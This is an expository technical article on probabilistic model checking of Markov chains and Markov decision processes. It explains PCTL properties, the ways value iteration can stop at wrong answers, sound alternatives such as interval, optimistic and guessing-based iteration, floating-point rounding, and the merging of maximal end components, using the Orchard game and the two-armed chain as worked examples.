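# Probabilistic model checking of Markov chains and Markov decision processes: algorithms, limits of scale, and use for AI safety claims

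## What a probabilistic model checker computes

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system is to do something when its behaviour is partly random. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states with probabilities of moving between them, and writes the property to check in a formal logic. A program called a model checker then calculates the probability that the property holds. The calculation covers every run the model allows, including rare ones that simulation can miss because it samples only some runs.

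Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, date the first algorithms to the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to prove that randomised programs work even if several processes run at once. Engineers and scientists have since applied the method to wireless protocols such as Bluetooth, airbags, pacemakers, chemical reactions inside cells and, more recently, robots. In 2005 McIver and Morgan used a model checker to test a mathematical conjecture about the worst starting configuration of a randomised algorithm, which took other researchers more than ten years to prove.

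Most of this work runs on a few mature tools. PRISM has its own modelling and property languages, and its manual lists Markov chains, Markov decision processes and several timed and partially observable variants among the models it accepts. Storm, an open-source model checker about ten years old, is designed for speed and can be called from Python. The third tool, mcsta, is part of the Modest toolset. Its code is independent of Storm's, so researchers run both to distinguish the merits of an algorithm from the effects of a particular implementation.

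Some researchers propose to certify AI systems in a similar way, by bounding the probability of harm in a mathematical model of the world. The scope of such a certificate would depend on how large a model the tools can handle.

### A model with five states

A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a choice of actions in each state, and the chosen action determines the probabilities of the next state. Formally, an MDP is a triple (S, A, δ), where S is a finite set of states, A is a finite set of actions, and δ(s, a)(s′) is the probability of moving to s′ after action a in state s. A Markov chain is an MDP with one action per state. The choice of action can represent a controller's decision. It can also represent something the modeller does not know, such as the order in which parallel processes take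 turns, as Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*.

In *The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues use a small example. A player starts in state I and wants to reach a goal, either by a slow route through state T or by a fast, risky route through state B.

| State | Action | Next state |
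|---|---|---|
| I | t | T with probability 0.1, I again with probability 0.9 |
| I | b | B |
| T | t | goal with probability 0.8, B with probability 0.2 |
| B | t | I |
| B | b | goal with probability 0.5, dead end with probability 0.5 |

The goal and the dead end are the fourth and fifth states. Each has a single action that leads back to itself, so a run that reaches either one stays there.

A policy is a rule that picks the action in each state. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, because only chance then determines the next state. A path is a sequence of states, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Under the policy that always picks t, the path that waits once in I, moves to T and then enters the goal has probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the paths on which it happens. Paths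 that reach the goal without visiting B have probabilities 0.08, 0.072, 0.0648 and so on, which add up to 0.8. With the remaining probability of 0.2, the player passes through B, returns to I and tries again, so the probability of eventually reaching the goal is 0.8 + 0.16 + 0.032 + … = 1.

Only I and B offer a choice, which leaves four policies that depend on the current state alone:

| Action in I | Action in B | Probability of ever reaching the goal | Expected steps until goal or dead end |
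|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | 1 | 14 |
| t | b | 0.9 | 11.2 |
| b | b | 0.5 | 2 |
| b | t | 0 | infinite |

The last policy shuttles between I and B for ever.

### The questions

The third column gives the most basic quantity, the reachability probability, which is the probability of ever entering a given set of target states. For an MDP, it has a maximum and a minimum over all policies, here 1 and 0. There are infinitely many policies, because a policy may toss coins or remember the whole history. However, Forejt and colleagues note that for reachability a deterministic policy without memory always attains the maximum and the minimum, so four rows are enough. Which extreme matters depends on the target. If the target is a failure state and an unpredictable environment makes the choices, the maximum is the worst case, and a safety claim has to be based on it.

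Step-bounded reachability is the probability of entering the target within a given number of steps. With two steps, the best plan is the risky route, which succeeds with probability 0.5, compared with 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for the slow route. With three steps, the best plan is to try t first and switch to b if the player is still in I, which succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54. The best action in I depends on the number of steps left, so the optimal policy needs a counter.

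To compute an expected reward, the modeller attaches numbers to states or actions (energy used, packets lost, time), and the tool computes the average total until the run reaches the target. With a reward of 1 per step, the minimum expected number of steps to the goal in the example is 14. Faster policies are excluded from this minimum because they can end in the dead end, and PRISM's developers chose to return infinity whenever the probability of missing the target is positive.

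Users write these questions in a logic, most often PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic). Its main operator is P, with a bound on a probability and, in square brackets, a statement about a path. Inside the brackets F means "at some time", G means "always", U means "until", and a number attached to one of them sets a limit in steps. Forejt and colleagues give examples of this kind:

- `P<0.05 [ F (sensor_fail1 & sensor_fail2) ]`: the probability that both sensors are ever down at the same time is below 5%.
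- `P<0.4 [ !fail_A U fail_B ]`: the probability that component B fails before component A does is below 40%.
- `!oper => P>=1 [ F P>0.99 [ G<=100 oper ] ]`: if the system is down, then with probability 1 it will get to a state from which it has a better than 99% chance of staying up for the next 100 steps.

The third formula has one P inside another. A model checker evaluates the inner part first, marking every state that satisfies it, and then uses the marked states as the target for the outer part. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a related language that allows more complex statements about a single path.

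For an MDP the bound must hold under every policy, as PRISM's *The P operator* explains. A tool therefore tests an upper bound against the maximum probability and a lower bound against the minimum. In the five-state example `P>=0.5 [ F goal ]` is false, because one policy never reaches the goal. To check whether some policy reaches the goal with probability at least 0.5, the user negates the opposite claim: `!P<0.5 [ F goal ]`, which is true here. The queries `Pmax=? [ F goal ]` and `Pmin=? [ F goal ]` return the maximum and minimum probabilities.

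### Why there is no discounting, and the price

Operations research and reinforcement learning use the same MDPs but usually multiply a reward that arrives after n steps by γⁿ, for some discount factor γ below 1. Verification leaves this factor out. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 1,000 would count about 0.00004 times as much as a failure at the start, which makes no sense if the question is whether a failure ever happens.

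The price appears in the Bellman update, the calculation at the centre of most algorithms for MDPs. It recomputes the value of a state from the current values of its possible successors:

x(s) ← max over actions a of Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · x(s′)

with min in place of max for minimum probabilities. With discounting, this update is a contraction. Given any two lists of values, one update reduces the largest difference between them to at most γ times what it was. Repeated updates must then approach a single solution at a known pace. Without discounting both guarantees are gone, and the five-state example already shows it. The minimum probabilities of reaching the goal satisfy

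x(I) = min(0.9·x(I) + 0.1·x(T), x(B)), x(T) = 0.8 + 0.2·x(B), x(B) = min(x(I), 0.5).

The true values are x(I) = x(B) = 0 and x(T) = 0.8. But x(I) = x(B) = 0.5 with x(T) = 0.9 also solves the equations, as does every common value of x(I) and x(B) between 0 and 0.5. A Bellman update leaves each of these solutions unchanged. The extra solutions exist because I and B form a loop, so each state can take its value from the other. Multiplying each right-hand side by a discount factor of 0.9 would leave only the solution with x(I) = x(B) = 0.

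Hartmanns and colleagues describe the running times of three algorithms. Value iteration, which repeats Bellman updates until the values settle, takes polynomial time for every fixed discount factor. Without discounting, it takes exponential time in the worst case and needs a much more careful stopping rule. Policy iteration, which starts from some policy and repeatedly improves it, also takes exponential time in the worst case. Linear programming still has a polynomial bound, although tools have traditionally avoided it for large models.

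Part of the remedy is a fast search of the model's graph, which a tool can run before any arithmetic to find states whose probability is exactly 0 or exactly 1. To find the states with minimum probability 0, the tool starts with the set R = {goal} and keeps adding each state in which every action has some chance of leading into R. It adds T, because T's only action can reach the goal. It doesn't add B or I, because action t leads from B only to I, and action b leads from I only to B. The search ends with R = {goal, T}, so every other state has minimum probability 0. With I and B fixed at 0, the equation for T gives 0.8 directly. For maximum probabilities, the tool adds each state in which at least one action has some chance of leading into R. Similar searches find the states with probability 1.

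These searches use only the set of possible transitions, so they are fast and free of rounding error. In the five-state example, they determine the maximum probability for every state, so no numerical step is needed.

### The Orchard game, from rules to policy

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) goes through the whole procedure on a children's board game called Orchard, in which the players work together to pick all the fruit from the trees before a raven arrives. They throw a die each round. If it shows a fruit, they pick one piece of that kind, if any is left. If it shows a basket, they pick a piece of their choice, and if it shows the raven, the raven moves one step closer. The full game has a six-sided die and four kinds of fruit with four pieces each, and the raven starts five steps away. A small version has a four-sided die and two kinds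 of fruit with two pieces each, and the raven starts two steps away.

**Model language.** The modeller first decides what a state has to contain. Because the game is cooperative, the number of players doesn't matter. The contents of the basket don't matter either, so a state contains only the fruit on each tree, the position of the raven and the current throw. Volk and colleagues write the model in both Python and the PRISM language. In PRISM, the line `[pickAPPLE] (apple>0) -> 1: (apple'=apple-1);` means that if apples are left, the action pickAPPLE removes one with probability 1.

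The tool builds the state space by generating all successors of the initial state, then their successors, and storing each new state until no more appear. This would never finish for a model with an unbounded counter, so the Python library that Volk and colleagues use limits the number of states. The small game has 90 states. While the game is on, there are 8 ways for some fruit to remain and 2 positions for the raven, which makes 16 states before a throw and 64 after one. The other 10 are final states, 8 in which the raven has won and 2 in which the players have won.

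For the question `Pmax=? [ F "PlayersWon" ]`, precomputation finds that 16 of the 90 states have probability 0, because the raven has arrived, or it is one step away and the die has just shown the raven. Another 10 have probability 1, because the players have won or have just thrown the face that lets them pick the last piece. Only the remaining 64 need numerical computation.

**Numerical solution.** With one cherry left and the raven one step away, two faces of the die win (cherry and basket), one loses, and the apple face changes nothing. The winning probability x satisfies x = ½ + ¼x, so x = 2/3. Working backwards through the states in the same way gives 329/576 ≈ 0.571181 for the start of the small game. Storm returns 0.5711805426, which first differs from the exact fraction in the eighth decimal place. With the best play, the probability of winning the full game is 0.6314. Volk and colleagues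 ran three algorithms on the full game, and the results agreed to six decimal places. Value iteration took 0.015 seconds and policy iteration took 0.24. When they loosened the precision setting from its default of one millionth to 0.1, Storm returned 0.5815.

**Policy extraction.** The best policy picks, in each state, an action that attains the maximum. Suppose one apple and two cherries are left, the raven is two steps away and the die shows the basket. Taking a cherry leaves one piece of each kind and a winning probability of 19/24, about 0.79. Taking the apple leaves two cherries and a winning probability of 20/27, about 0.74, because every later throw of an apple would be wasted. When actions tie, choosing any maximizing action can produce a policy that fails. In the five-state example, states I, T and B all have maximum probability 1, so b and t tie in state I, but the policy that plays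 b in I and t in B never reaches the goal. Forejt and colleagues avoid this by having value iteration change its recorded action only when the new one is strictly better.

A policy for the full game is a list with one entry per state, which is too long for a person to read. Volk and colleagues first obtained a decision tree 15 layers deep. They then allowed the tree to test which kind of fruit has the most pieces left, and used a synthesis tool to search for a winning policy that fits in a small decision tree. Within a minute, the tool found one that amounts to picking from the fullest fruit tree.

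Once the tool has a policy, it can compute other properties of the resulting Markov chain. The policy that maximizes the probability of winning collects all the cherries with probability 0.77, compared with 0.91 for a policy chosen only to collect the cherries. The expected length of the game is between 20.88 and 22.34 rounds, depending on the players' choices.

All these figures hold for a fair die. Volk and colleagues also built an interval MDP, a model whose transition probabilities are known only to lie between a lower and an upper bound, and let each face have any probability from 5/36 to 7/36. The best achievable winning probability is then 0.4315 if the die's probabilities are the least favourable the intervals allow, and 0.7961 if they are the most favourable. They observe that this small uncertainty affects the result much more than the players' choices do. A safety claim computed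 to six correct decimals therefore means little if the probabilities that went into the model are off by a few hundredths.

### State explosion

The full Orchard game has 22,469 states, a number that follows from its rules. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 ways for some fruit to remain, 5 raven positions, and 7 situations for each combination (before the throw, or after one of six results). Multiplying these gives 21,840 states, and final positions add 629. With a fifth kind of fruit and a seventh face on the die, the same count gives 128,089 states. With ten kinds of fruit and twelve faces, it gives about 645 million, although the rules would still fit on one page.

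In the PRISM language, a model consists of modules with variables, and a state of the model is one combination of values of all the variables. A model with k variables of m values each can have up to mᵏ states. Ten variables with ten values each allow ten billion states, and a list with one eight-byte number per state would fill 80 gigabytes. This exponential growth in the number of states as variables are added is called state explosion, and it affects every modelling language of this type.

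The formula gives an upper limit, and the reachable part is often smaller. The PRISM version of Orchard has seven variables that allow 52,500 combinations, of which fewer than half can occur. In an example from the PRISM manual, two processes with three possible values each must not be in a critical section together, and 8 of the 9 combinations are reachable. With twenty such processes, of which at most one may be in the critical section at a time, about 11.5 million of the 3.5 billion combinations are reachable. The number of reachable combinations still roughly doubles with each added process.

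According to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022), checking a formula takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP, so the difficulty is the size itself. Tools can shrink a model when it has a regular structure. For the full Orchard game, Storm reduces the number of states by 95% by merging those that behave alike, and it can store the 44,954 transitions in a compressed diagram with 946 nodes.

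## A chain on which value iteration stops at the wrong answer

The number of Bellman updates a solver needs, like the number of states, limits what a tool can check. Even a very small model can require billions of updates before the computed probabilities are close to the true ones. Value iteration, the most widely used algorithm, may stop long before that and return a wrong probability without warning. On one Markov chain with 61 states, it gives 0 as the probability of reaching the goal, although the true probability is 1/2.

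### The algorithm and its stopping rule

To compute a maximum reachability probability, value iteration takes three steps.

1. After the graph search, the states that cannot reach the goal keep the value 0 throughout, and the goal states keep the value 1. All other states are undecided, and their estimates start at 0.
2. The solver applies a Bellman update to every undecided state, which turns the estimates xₖ into xₖ₊₁.
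3. If every estimate has changed by less than a threshold ε, the solver returns the estimate for the initial state. Otherwise it repeats step 2.

After k updates, xₖ(s) is the highest probability of reaching the goal from s within k steps. The estimates therefore never fall, and they never exceed the true values.

The default threshold in most tools is one millionth. Some settings apply it to the absolute change, and others to the relative change (the change divided by the new estimate). *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) points out that in either case the threshold has in general no formal relation to the error of the final answer. The rule measures how fast the estimates change, and a slowly changing estimate can still be far from its limit.

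The procedure above stores two lists of estimates, old and new. Gauss-Seidel value iteration stores a single list and overwrites each estimate as soon as it has a new one, so later states in the same sweep use the new values. It approaches the same limit, often in fewer sweeps, depending on the order of the states. Both versions need memory proportional to the number of states. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, JafariRaviz et al., 2025) gives this as one reason tools prefer value iteration to linear programming.

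### Two arms of length n

In *Reachability in MDPs* (2014), Haddad and Monmege listed the lack of a stopping rule among the open problems of value iteration. PRISM decided when to stop by comparing two successive estimates, and their *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (2016) stressed that this guarantees nothing about the result. Their example chain has since become a well-known hard case for value iteration.

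The chain has states numbered from −n to n and starts in state 0. State n is the goal and state −n is a dead end. From state 0, the chain moves to 1 or −1, each with probability 1/2. From any other state between −n and n, it moves one step further from 0 with probability 1/2 and returns to 0 with probability 1/2. With probability 1, it eventually reaches n or −n. By symmetry, the probability of reaching the goal is 1/2.

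With n = 30, the first update raises the estimate for state 29 from 0 to 1/2. The second raises the estimate for state 28 to 1/4 and leaves state 29 unchanged, because the estimate for state 0 is still 0. In general, update k raises the estimate for state 30 − k to 2⁻ᵏ and changes nothing else. State 0 would get its first positive estimate at update 30. It would be 2⁻³⁰, about one billionth, which is the probability of 30 successful steps in a row.

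With an absolute threshold of one millionth, the solver stops before that point, at update 20, because the only change in that update is 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.00000095. It returns 0 for state 0.

If state 30 represents a failure, a tool that works this way will report that `P<0.05 [ F fail ]` is true. The estimates approach the true value from below, so in exact arithmetic stopping early always underestimates the probability of failure.

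The relative test does a little better, because it cannot stop while some estimate is rising from 0, which counts as a change of 100%. After update 30, the estimate for state 0 grows by only about a third of 2⁻³⁰ per update. After roughly a million updates, the relative change drops below one millionth and the solver returns about 0.0003. With the absolute test, Gauss-Seidel updating can cause an even earlier stop. If each sweep starts at state 29 and works inwards, the first sweep raises the estimate for state 0 to 2⁻³⁰. The second changes every estimate by far less than a millionth, so the solver stops with an answer below two billionths.

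Value iteration also stops at wrong answers on less extreme models. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, ran PRISM and Storm on a five-state MDP with a maximum probability of 0.75. With a threshold of one millionth, both tools returned 0.7248, an error about 25,000 times the threshold. Tightening the threshold a hundredfold gave 0.7497. Hartmanns and colleagues made the two-armed chain harder by adding an action in each state that jumps straight to one of the two ends with equal probability. For n = 20, the true minimum and maximum probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3, but Storm and mcsta, running plain value iteration, both returned 0.247 and 0.500. In early iterations, jumping appears optimal in every state, and the advantage of moving step by step spreads inwards only slowly.

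Value iteration does better on most practical models. Hartmanns and Kaminski tested 94 cases from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set (QVBS), the standard collection of models for comparing these tools. Where they had a reference result, plain value iteration was usually right, but it gave some wrong answers, more often for expected rewards than for probabilities. A user cannot tell from the output alone whether an answer is right.

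### Interval iteration

One remedy is to run a second sequence from above. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that two research groups found it independently about a decade earlier, one of them being Haddad and Monmege. Interval iteration works as follows:

1. Start a lower list of estimates at 0 for all undecided states, as before, and an upper list at 1.
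2. Apply the Bellman update to both lists. The true value always lies between them.
3. Stop when the two lists differ by less than 2ε in every state, and return the midpoint for the initial state. Its error is below ε.

In an MDP, the upper list can get stuck above the true value, so the tool must first merge loops in which a policy can stay forever. The two-armed chain has no such loops, because every run eventually reaches one of the ends.

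On a Markov chain, the gap between the two lists is the probability that the run is still undecided after k steps. For n = 30, the interval for state 0 stays at [0, 1] for the first 29 updates and becomes [2⁻³⁰, 1 − 2⁻³⁰] after update 30. A run from state 0 takes 3 · 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2 steps on average to reach an end, which is about 1.6 billion for n = 30, and the gap shrinks correspondingly slowly. The table compares plain value iteration with interval iteration on the chain, both with an absolute ε of one millionth.

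| n | States | Answer of value iteration | Updates needed by interval iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.4985 | about 20,000 |
| 20 | 41 | 0.000001 | about 21 million |
| 30 | 61 | 0 | about 21 billion |

Interval iteration is sound, meaning that in exact arithmetic its answer is guaranteed to lie within the stated error. On a hard model it therefore runs out of time instead of returning an incorrect result of zero, which is much better for a safety claim.

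A solver can also stop at the right time without an upper list, by computing in advance how many updates are enough. Haddad and Monmege proved the bound this requires. Let η be the smallest positive transition probability in the model, and suppose that, whatever the policy, every state has some path of at most I steps to a decided state. Then the probability of being undecided after m · I steps is at most (1 − ηᴵ)ᵐ. For the chain with n = 30, η is 1/2 and I is 30, and the bound gives about 420 billion updates, some twenty times as many as interval iteration needs. With an upper list, the number of updates depends on the actual model, so the solver finishes quickly on an easy one.

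Interval iteration can still be slow, even on small models. On Quatmann and Katoen's five-state MDP, it took about 300,000 updates in both PRISM and Storm. Expected rewards also lack an obvious starting upper bound like the 1 used for probabilities. Tools have to derive one from the model's graph, and Hartmanns and Kaminski found that this bound was often so loose that it caused many extra updates.

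### Sound value iteration

Quatmann and Katoen obtain the upper bound during the computation. For each undecided state s, their algorithm, sound value iteration, uses ordinary updates to compute the probability xₖ(s) of reaching the goal within k steps and the probability yₖ(s) of still being undecided after k steps.

In a Markov chain, a run that reaches the goal either does so within k steps or is still undecided at step k and reaches it later. If no undecided state has a true value above u, the probability of reaching the goal from s is therefore at most xₖ(s) + yₖ(s) · u. Let v be the highest true value of any undecided state. For the state with that value, v itself can serve as u, so v ≤ xₖ + yₖ · v, which gives v ≤ xₖ / (1 − yₖ). That state is not known in advance, so the algorithm computes xₖ(s) / (1 − yₖ(s)) for every undecided state and takes the largest ratio as u. By the same argument,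 the smallest ratio is a lower bound ℓ. The solver stops when yₖ · (u − ℓ) for the initial state is below 2ε.

The ratio is the share of successes among the runs that have already ended. Quatmann and Katoen give the example of a five-state chain with a true value of 0.75. After three updates, a run from the start has reached the goal with probability only 0.00003 and is undecided with probability 0.99996, so plain value iteration would still be far from 0.75. But the ratio is exactly 0.75 in all three undecided states, so u and ℓ coincide and the algorithm stops with the correct answer.

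Sound value iteration saves little on the two-armed chain. For n = 30 it needs about 20 billion updates instead of 21 billion. No bound exists for the first 29 updates, because a run from state 0 is certain to be undecided and the ratio would be 0 divided by 0. After that, the ratio is close to 1 in state 29, next to the goal, and close to 0 in state −29, next to the dead end. So u and ℓ stay far apart, and the bounds converge almost only because yₖ shrinks.

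MDPs need an additional safeguard because the policy that looks best over k steps depends on the value of remaining undecided, and therefore on u. If the algorithm computed u only from the ratios of its current policy, u could fall below the true value. In one of Quatmann and Katoen's examples, the ratios give an upper bound of 0.29 after two updates, although the true maximum is 0.5. The algorithm therefore also computes the smallest u for which its chosen actions remain the best, and it never lowers the upper bound below that value. In the example, this keeps the bound at 0.75. On 130 benchmark cases, the method was about 20% faster than interval iteration on average.

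### Optimistic value iteration

Plain value iteration usually gives the right answer but doesn't prove that it is right, and Hartmanns and Kaminski built optimistic value iteration on that observation. The solver runs plain value iteration until it stops, adds ε to each estimate (or multiplies it by 1 + ε for relative precision), and uses a single Bellman update to check whether the raised estimates are upper bounds. If the update increases none of them, each is at least as large as the true value.

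For the proof, call the raised list u and suppose that one update does not increase it in any state. Updates preserve order, so if one list is at least as large as another in every state, it still is after both are updated. Further updates therefore cannot increase u either. Value iteration starts from the all-zero list, which is no larger than u, so its estimates never exceed u after any number of updates. These estimates climb to the true values, so u cannot be below the true values in any state.

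Their worked example, with ε = 0.05, contains a state whose best action leads to the equation x = 0.1 + 0.8x, so its true value is 0.5. Value iteration stops at 0.42, which is 0.08 too low. The solver adds ε to get 0.47 as a guess at an upper bound, but an update raises this to 0.1 + 0.8 · 0.47 = 0.476. The solver therefore rejects the guess, tightens its stopping threshold to 0.008 and resumes. It stops again at 0.4738 and guesses 0.5238, which an update lowers to 0.5190. The guesses for the other states don't rise either, so 0.5238 is a proven upper bound. The lower estimate is now 0.4790, and the solver returns the midpoint of 0.4790 and 0.5190, which is 0.4990.

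An update can also raise some entries and lower others. The solver then keeps updating both lists, much like interval iteration, until an update no longer does both. Hartmanns and Kaminski could not rule out models on which the algorithm runs forever, although it finished on every benchmark they tried. It usually took less than 50% longer than plain value iteration. One exception was the Haddad-Monmege chain, on which plain value iteration finished quickly but gave the wrong answer. With n = 30, the raised list cannot be an upper bound until the lower estimate for state 0 is within a millionth of 1/2, which again takes about 21 billion updates.

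### Guessing the value of a single state

Chatterjee and colleagues point out that all these variants share the exponential worst case of plain value iteration, even on Markov chains. Their own method, value iteration with guessing, breaks the slow loop by treating a guessed value for a state inside it as the true value.

On the two-armed chain, suppose the solver fixes the value of state 0 at some guess γ. State 0 then acts as an end state, so every run from another state ends within 29 steps if n = 30, and 29 updates give the exact values of all the others. One more update, for state 0 itself, returns γ + 2⁻³⁰ · (1 − 2γ). This is larger than γ if γ is below 1/2 and smaller if γ is above it. The true value therefore lies above the guess whenever the update raises it, and Chatterjee and colleagues use a general theorem that this test is valid for any state of a Markov chain. The solver can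 then halve the interval with each guess. Twenty guesses, at 30 updates each, narrow it to a millionth, which makes about 600 updates in place of 21 billion. (On this chain, the first guess, halfway between 0 and 1, happens to be correct.)

For an arbitrary Markov chain, the solver must decide which states to guess. The theoretical version of the algorithm sorts the states into levels by their distance from the nearest decided state. If there are more than √N levels, where N is the number of states, it picks the level with the fewest states from the middle third of the levels and marks those states for guessing. The marked states now count as decided, which cuts the number of levels by at least a third. The algorithm repeats this until at most √N levels remain, and it marks at most 9√N states in total. The guesses are nested, because testing a guess for one marked state requires solving the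 chain for the remaining marked states.

For reachability, the bound on the number of Bellman updates is (N · log(1/ε) / δ)^O(√N), where δ is the smallest transition probability. The preparation takes almost linear time. The exponent grows with √N instead of N, so the bound is subexponential, though still far from polynomial. The smaller exponent helps only in large chains. For the chain with 61 states, 9√N is about 70, which is more than the number of states. Whether a similar bound holds for MDPs remains open, because the levels that would give it depend on the optimal policy, which the solver is trying to find.

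The practical version guesses fewer states. It prefers those with wide intervals and strong connections to other states, and it alternates guesses with ordinary updates. Chatterjee and colleagues implemented it in Storm and ran it on all 636 cases of the QVBS, with a limit of 600 seconds each. They set aside 162 cases in which at least one algorithm failed or ran out of time. In nearly all of these, every algorithm failed. The other 474 cases fell into four groups:

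| Group | Cases |
|---|---|
| Every variant finishes within 0.1 seconds | 170 |
| Slowest and fastest variants within 10% of each other | 135 |
| An earlier variant is fastest | 83 |
| Guessing is fastest | 86 |

In the last group, guessing was on average 1.28 times as fast as sound value iteration, 1.33 times as fast as interval iteration and 2.71 times as fast as optimistic value iteration. These averages cover only the cases where guessing was fastest, so they overstate its advantage on a typical model. Where an earlier variant was fastest, its average margin was at most 1.16. Among the few hard cases that only some variants could solve, sound value iteration solved seven, optimistic value iteration six, and guessing and interval iteration three each. A subexponential bound for chains has so far brought a moderate gain on some benchmarks, but has not made previously unsolvable ones solvable.

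### Rounding

The guarantees of all these algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but most solvers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In the usual double precision, neighbouring numbers between 1/4 and 1/2 are 2⁻⁵⁴ apart. On the two-armed chain with n = 60, a single update can raise the estimate for state 0 by at most 2⁻⁶⁰, so the increase is lost in rounding long before the estimate reaches 1/2. Hartmanns and colleagues conclude that for large enough n, a sound algorithm in floating-point arithmetic can no longer converge to the correct result. Guessing fails for the same reason. For a guess of 0.3, the update should add 0.4 · 2⁻⁶⁰, but this is also lost in rounding, so the comparison can't show whether the true value is above or below the guess.

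Rounding can also make the bounds themselves wrong. If a solver rounds a lower estimate up, the estimate may end up above the true value, and the reported interval may then miss that value. Exact fractions avoid this but take considerably longer to compute. A faster remedy is to round every lower estimate down and every upper estimate up. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) presents a floating-point version of interval iteration with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Careful rounding keeps an interval valid but cannot make it shrink, so on the chain with n = 60 the upper and lower estimates would still stop far apart.

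## A loop in which a policy can stay for ever: maximal end components

Interval iteration stops only if its upper and lower lists converge to the same values. In some MDPs they never do, and two states that lead to each other are enough to cause this. The following MDP has four states: s, t, a goal and a dead end.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| s | go | t |
| s | exit | goal with probability 0.5, dead end with probability 0.5 |
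| t | back | s |

A policy can move between s and t for as long as it likes, but only the exit leads to the goal. The maximum probability of reaching the goal is therefore 1/2 from both states. The graph search doesn't settle them, because it finds only probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. The solver has to apply the Bellman updates

x(s) ← max(x(t), 1/2), x(t) ← x(s).

The lower list starts at 0 and reaches 1/2 in both states after two updates. The upper list starts at 1 and never falls, because in every update s takes the value 1 from t and t takes the value 1 from s. The interval therefore stays at [1/2, 1]. If the goal stands for a failure, the claim `P<0.6 [ F fail ]` is true, but interval iteration can never confirm it.

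Optimistic value iteration happens to succeed here because an update doesn't raise its guess of 1/2 + ε for both states. But Hartmanns and colleagues found that it also failed to terminate on several other models with such loops.

### Merging the loop

The remedy is to replace s and t with a single state m that keeps only the exit. The update for m is x(m) ← ½ · 1 + ½ · 0, so one update brings both lists to 1/2. Merging does not change the answer, because a policy can always get from either state to the other, so both have the same maximum probability.

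Quatmann and Katoen describe the general transformation, which merges each such set into one state and keeps only the actions that lead out of the set. When the tool converts the result into a policy for the original MDP, the policy moves around inside the set until it reaches the state with the chosen exit. In the example, the policy chooses back in t and exit in s.

Minimum probabilities are simpler to handle. As Kohlen and colleagues explain, a policy can avoid the goal by staying in the loop for ever, so the tool gives all the loop's states the value 0 and merges them into the dead end.

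A discount factor would also break the loop. The algorithm for interval MDPs in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) first fixes the states with probability 0 or 1 and then multiplies each update of the upper list by a factor α below 1. The upper list can then fall, but it can fall too far. In the four-state MDP, the upper value of s would fall to α/2, slightly less than the true value.

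Merging relies on a single policy making all the choices. In a stochastic game, two players with opposite aims, such as a controller and a hostile environment, choose the actions. One player may stop the other from reaching a good exit, so states in the same loop can have different values. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger (2023), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives*, point out that the sets that can safely be merged depend on the values the solver has yet to compute. Their algorithm therefore groups states only temporarily, according to the current bounds.

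### Three definitions

A strongly connected component (SCC) is a maximal set of states in which a path leads from each state to every other. A path may use any action and any outcome with positive probability. In the five-state example of the first section, the states I, T and B form an SCC because the player can go from I to T, from T to B and from B back to I. But the only action in T leads to the goal with probability 0.8, so no policy can keep visiting all three states for ever.

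An end component excludes this kind of luck. It consists of a set of states and some of their actions, and Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, define it by two conditions:

1. Every possible successor of each of these actions is in the set.
2. Using only these actions, a path leads from each state of the set to every other.

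In the five-state example, I and B form an end component with action b in I and action t in B. A policy that uses only the actions of an end component never leaves it. If the policy picks among those actions at random, it visits every state in the component infinitely often with probability 1.

A maximal end component (MEC) is an end component that is not contained in a larger one. If two end components share a state, their union is also an end component, because a path can cross from one to the other through the shared state. *An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (2011) uses this fact to conclude that each state belongs to at most one MEC. Tools can therefore merge each MEC into a single state without choosing between overlapping candidates. A single state with an action that leads back to itself, such as the goal, can be a trivial MEC.

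### Finding the components

The standard algorithm finds all the MECs of an MDP with three steps.

1. Find the SCCs of the model's graph.
2. In each SCC, remove every action that has some chance of leaving it. If a state has no actions left, remove the state and every action that can lead to it, and continue until there is nothing more to remove.
3. If step 2 removed nothing from an SCC, report it as a MEC. Otherwise, return to step 1 with whatever is left of it.

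In the five-state example, the goal and the dead end are each an SCC, and step 3 reports them immediately. In the SCC of I, T and B, step 2 removes the only action of T and action b of B, because both can lead to the goal. It then removes T, which has no actions left, and action t of I, which can lead to T. The second round starts with the remaining actions, b in I and t in B. It finds one SCC, made up of I and B, and removes nothing from it, so this SCC is a MEC.

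Finding the SCCs takes time proportional to the number of transitions m, but the algorithm may need many rounds. For example, a model might have 1,000 states in a row, where in each state a policy can wait or take a step that goes left or right with probability 1/2 each. At the right end, a step may leave the row. The first round removes only the step action of state 1,000. That state can still wait, so it remains in the model, but it can no longer reach the others. In the second round it is an SCC of its own, so a step from state 999 can now leave state 999's SCC, and the algorithm removes that action too. After about 1,000 rounds and half a million visits to states, the algorithm returns each state as a separate trivial MEC.

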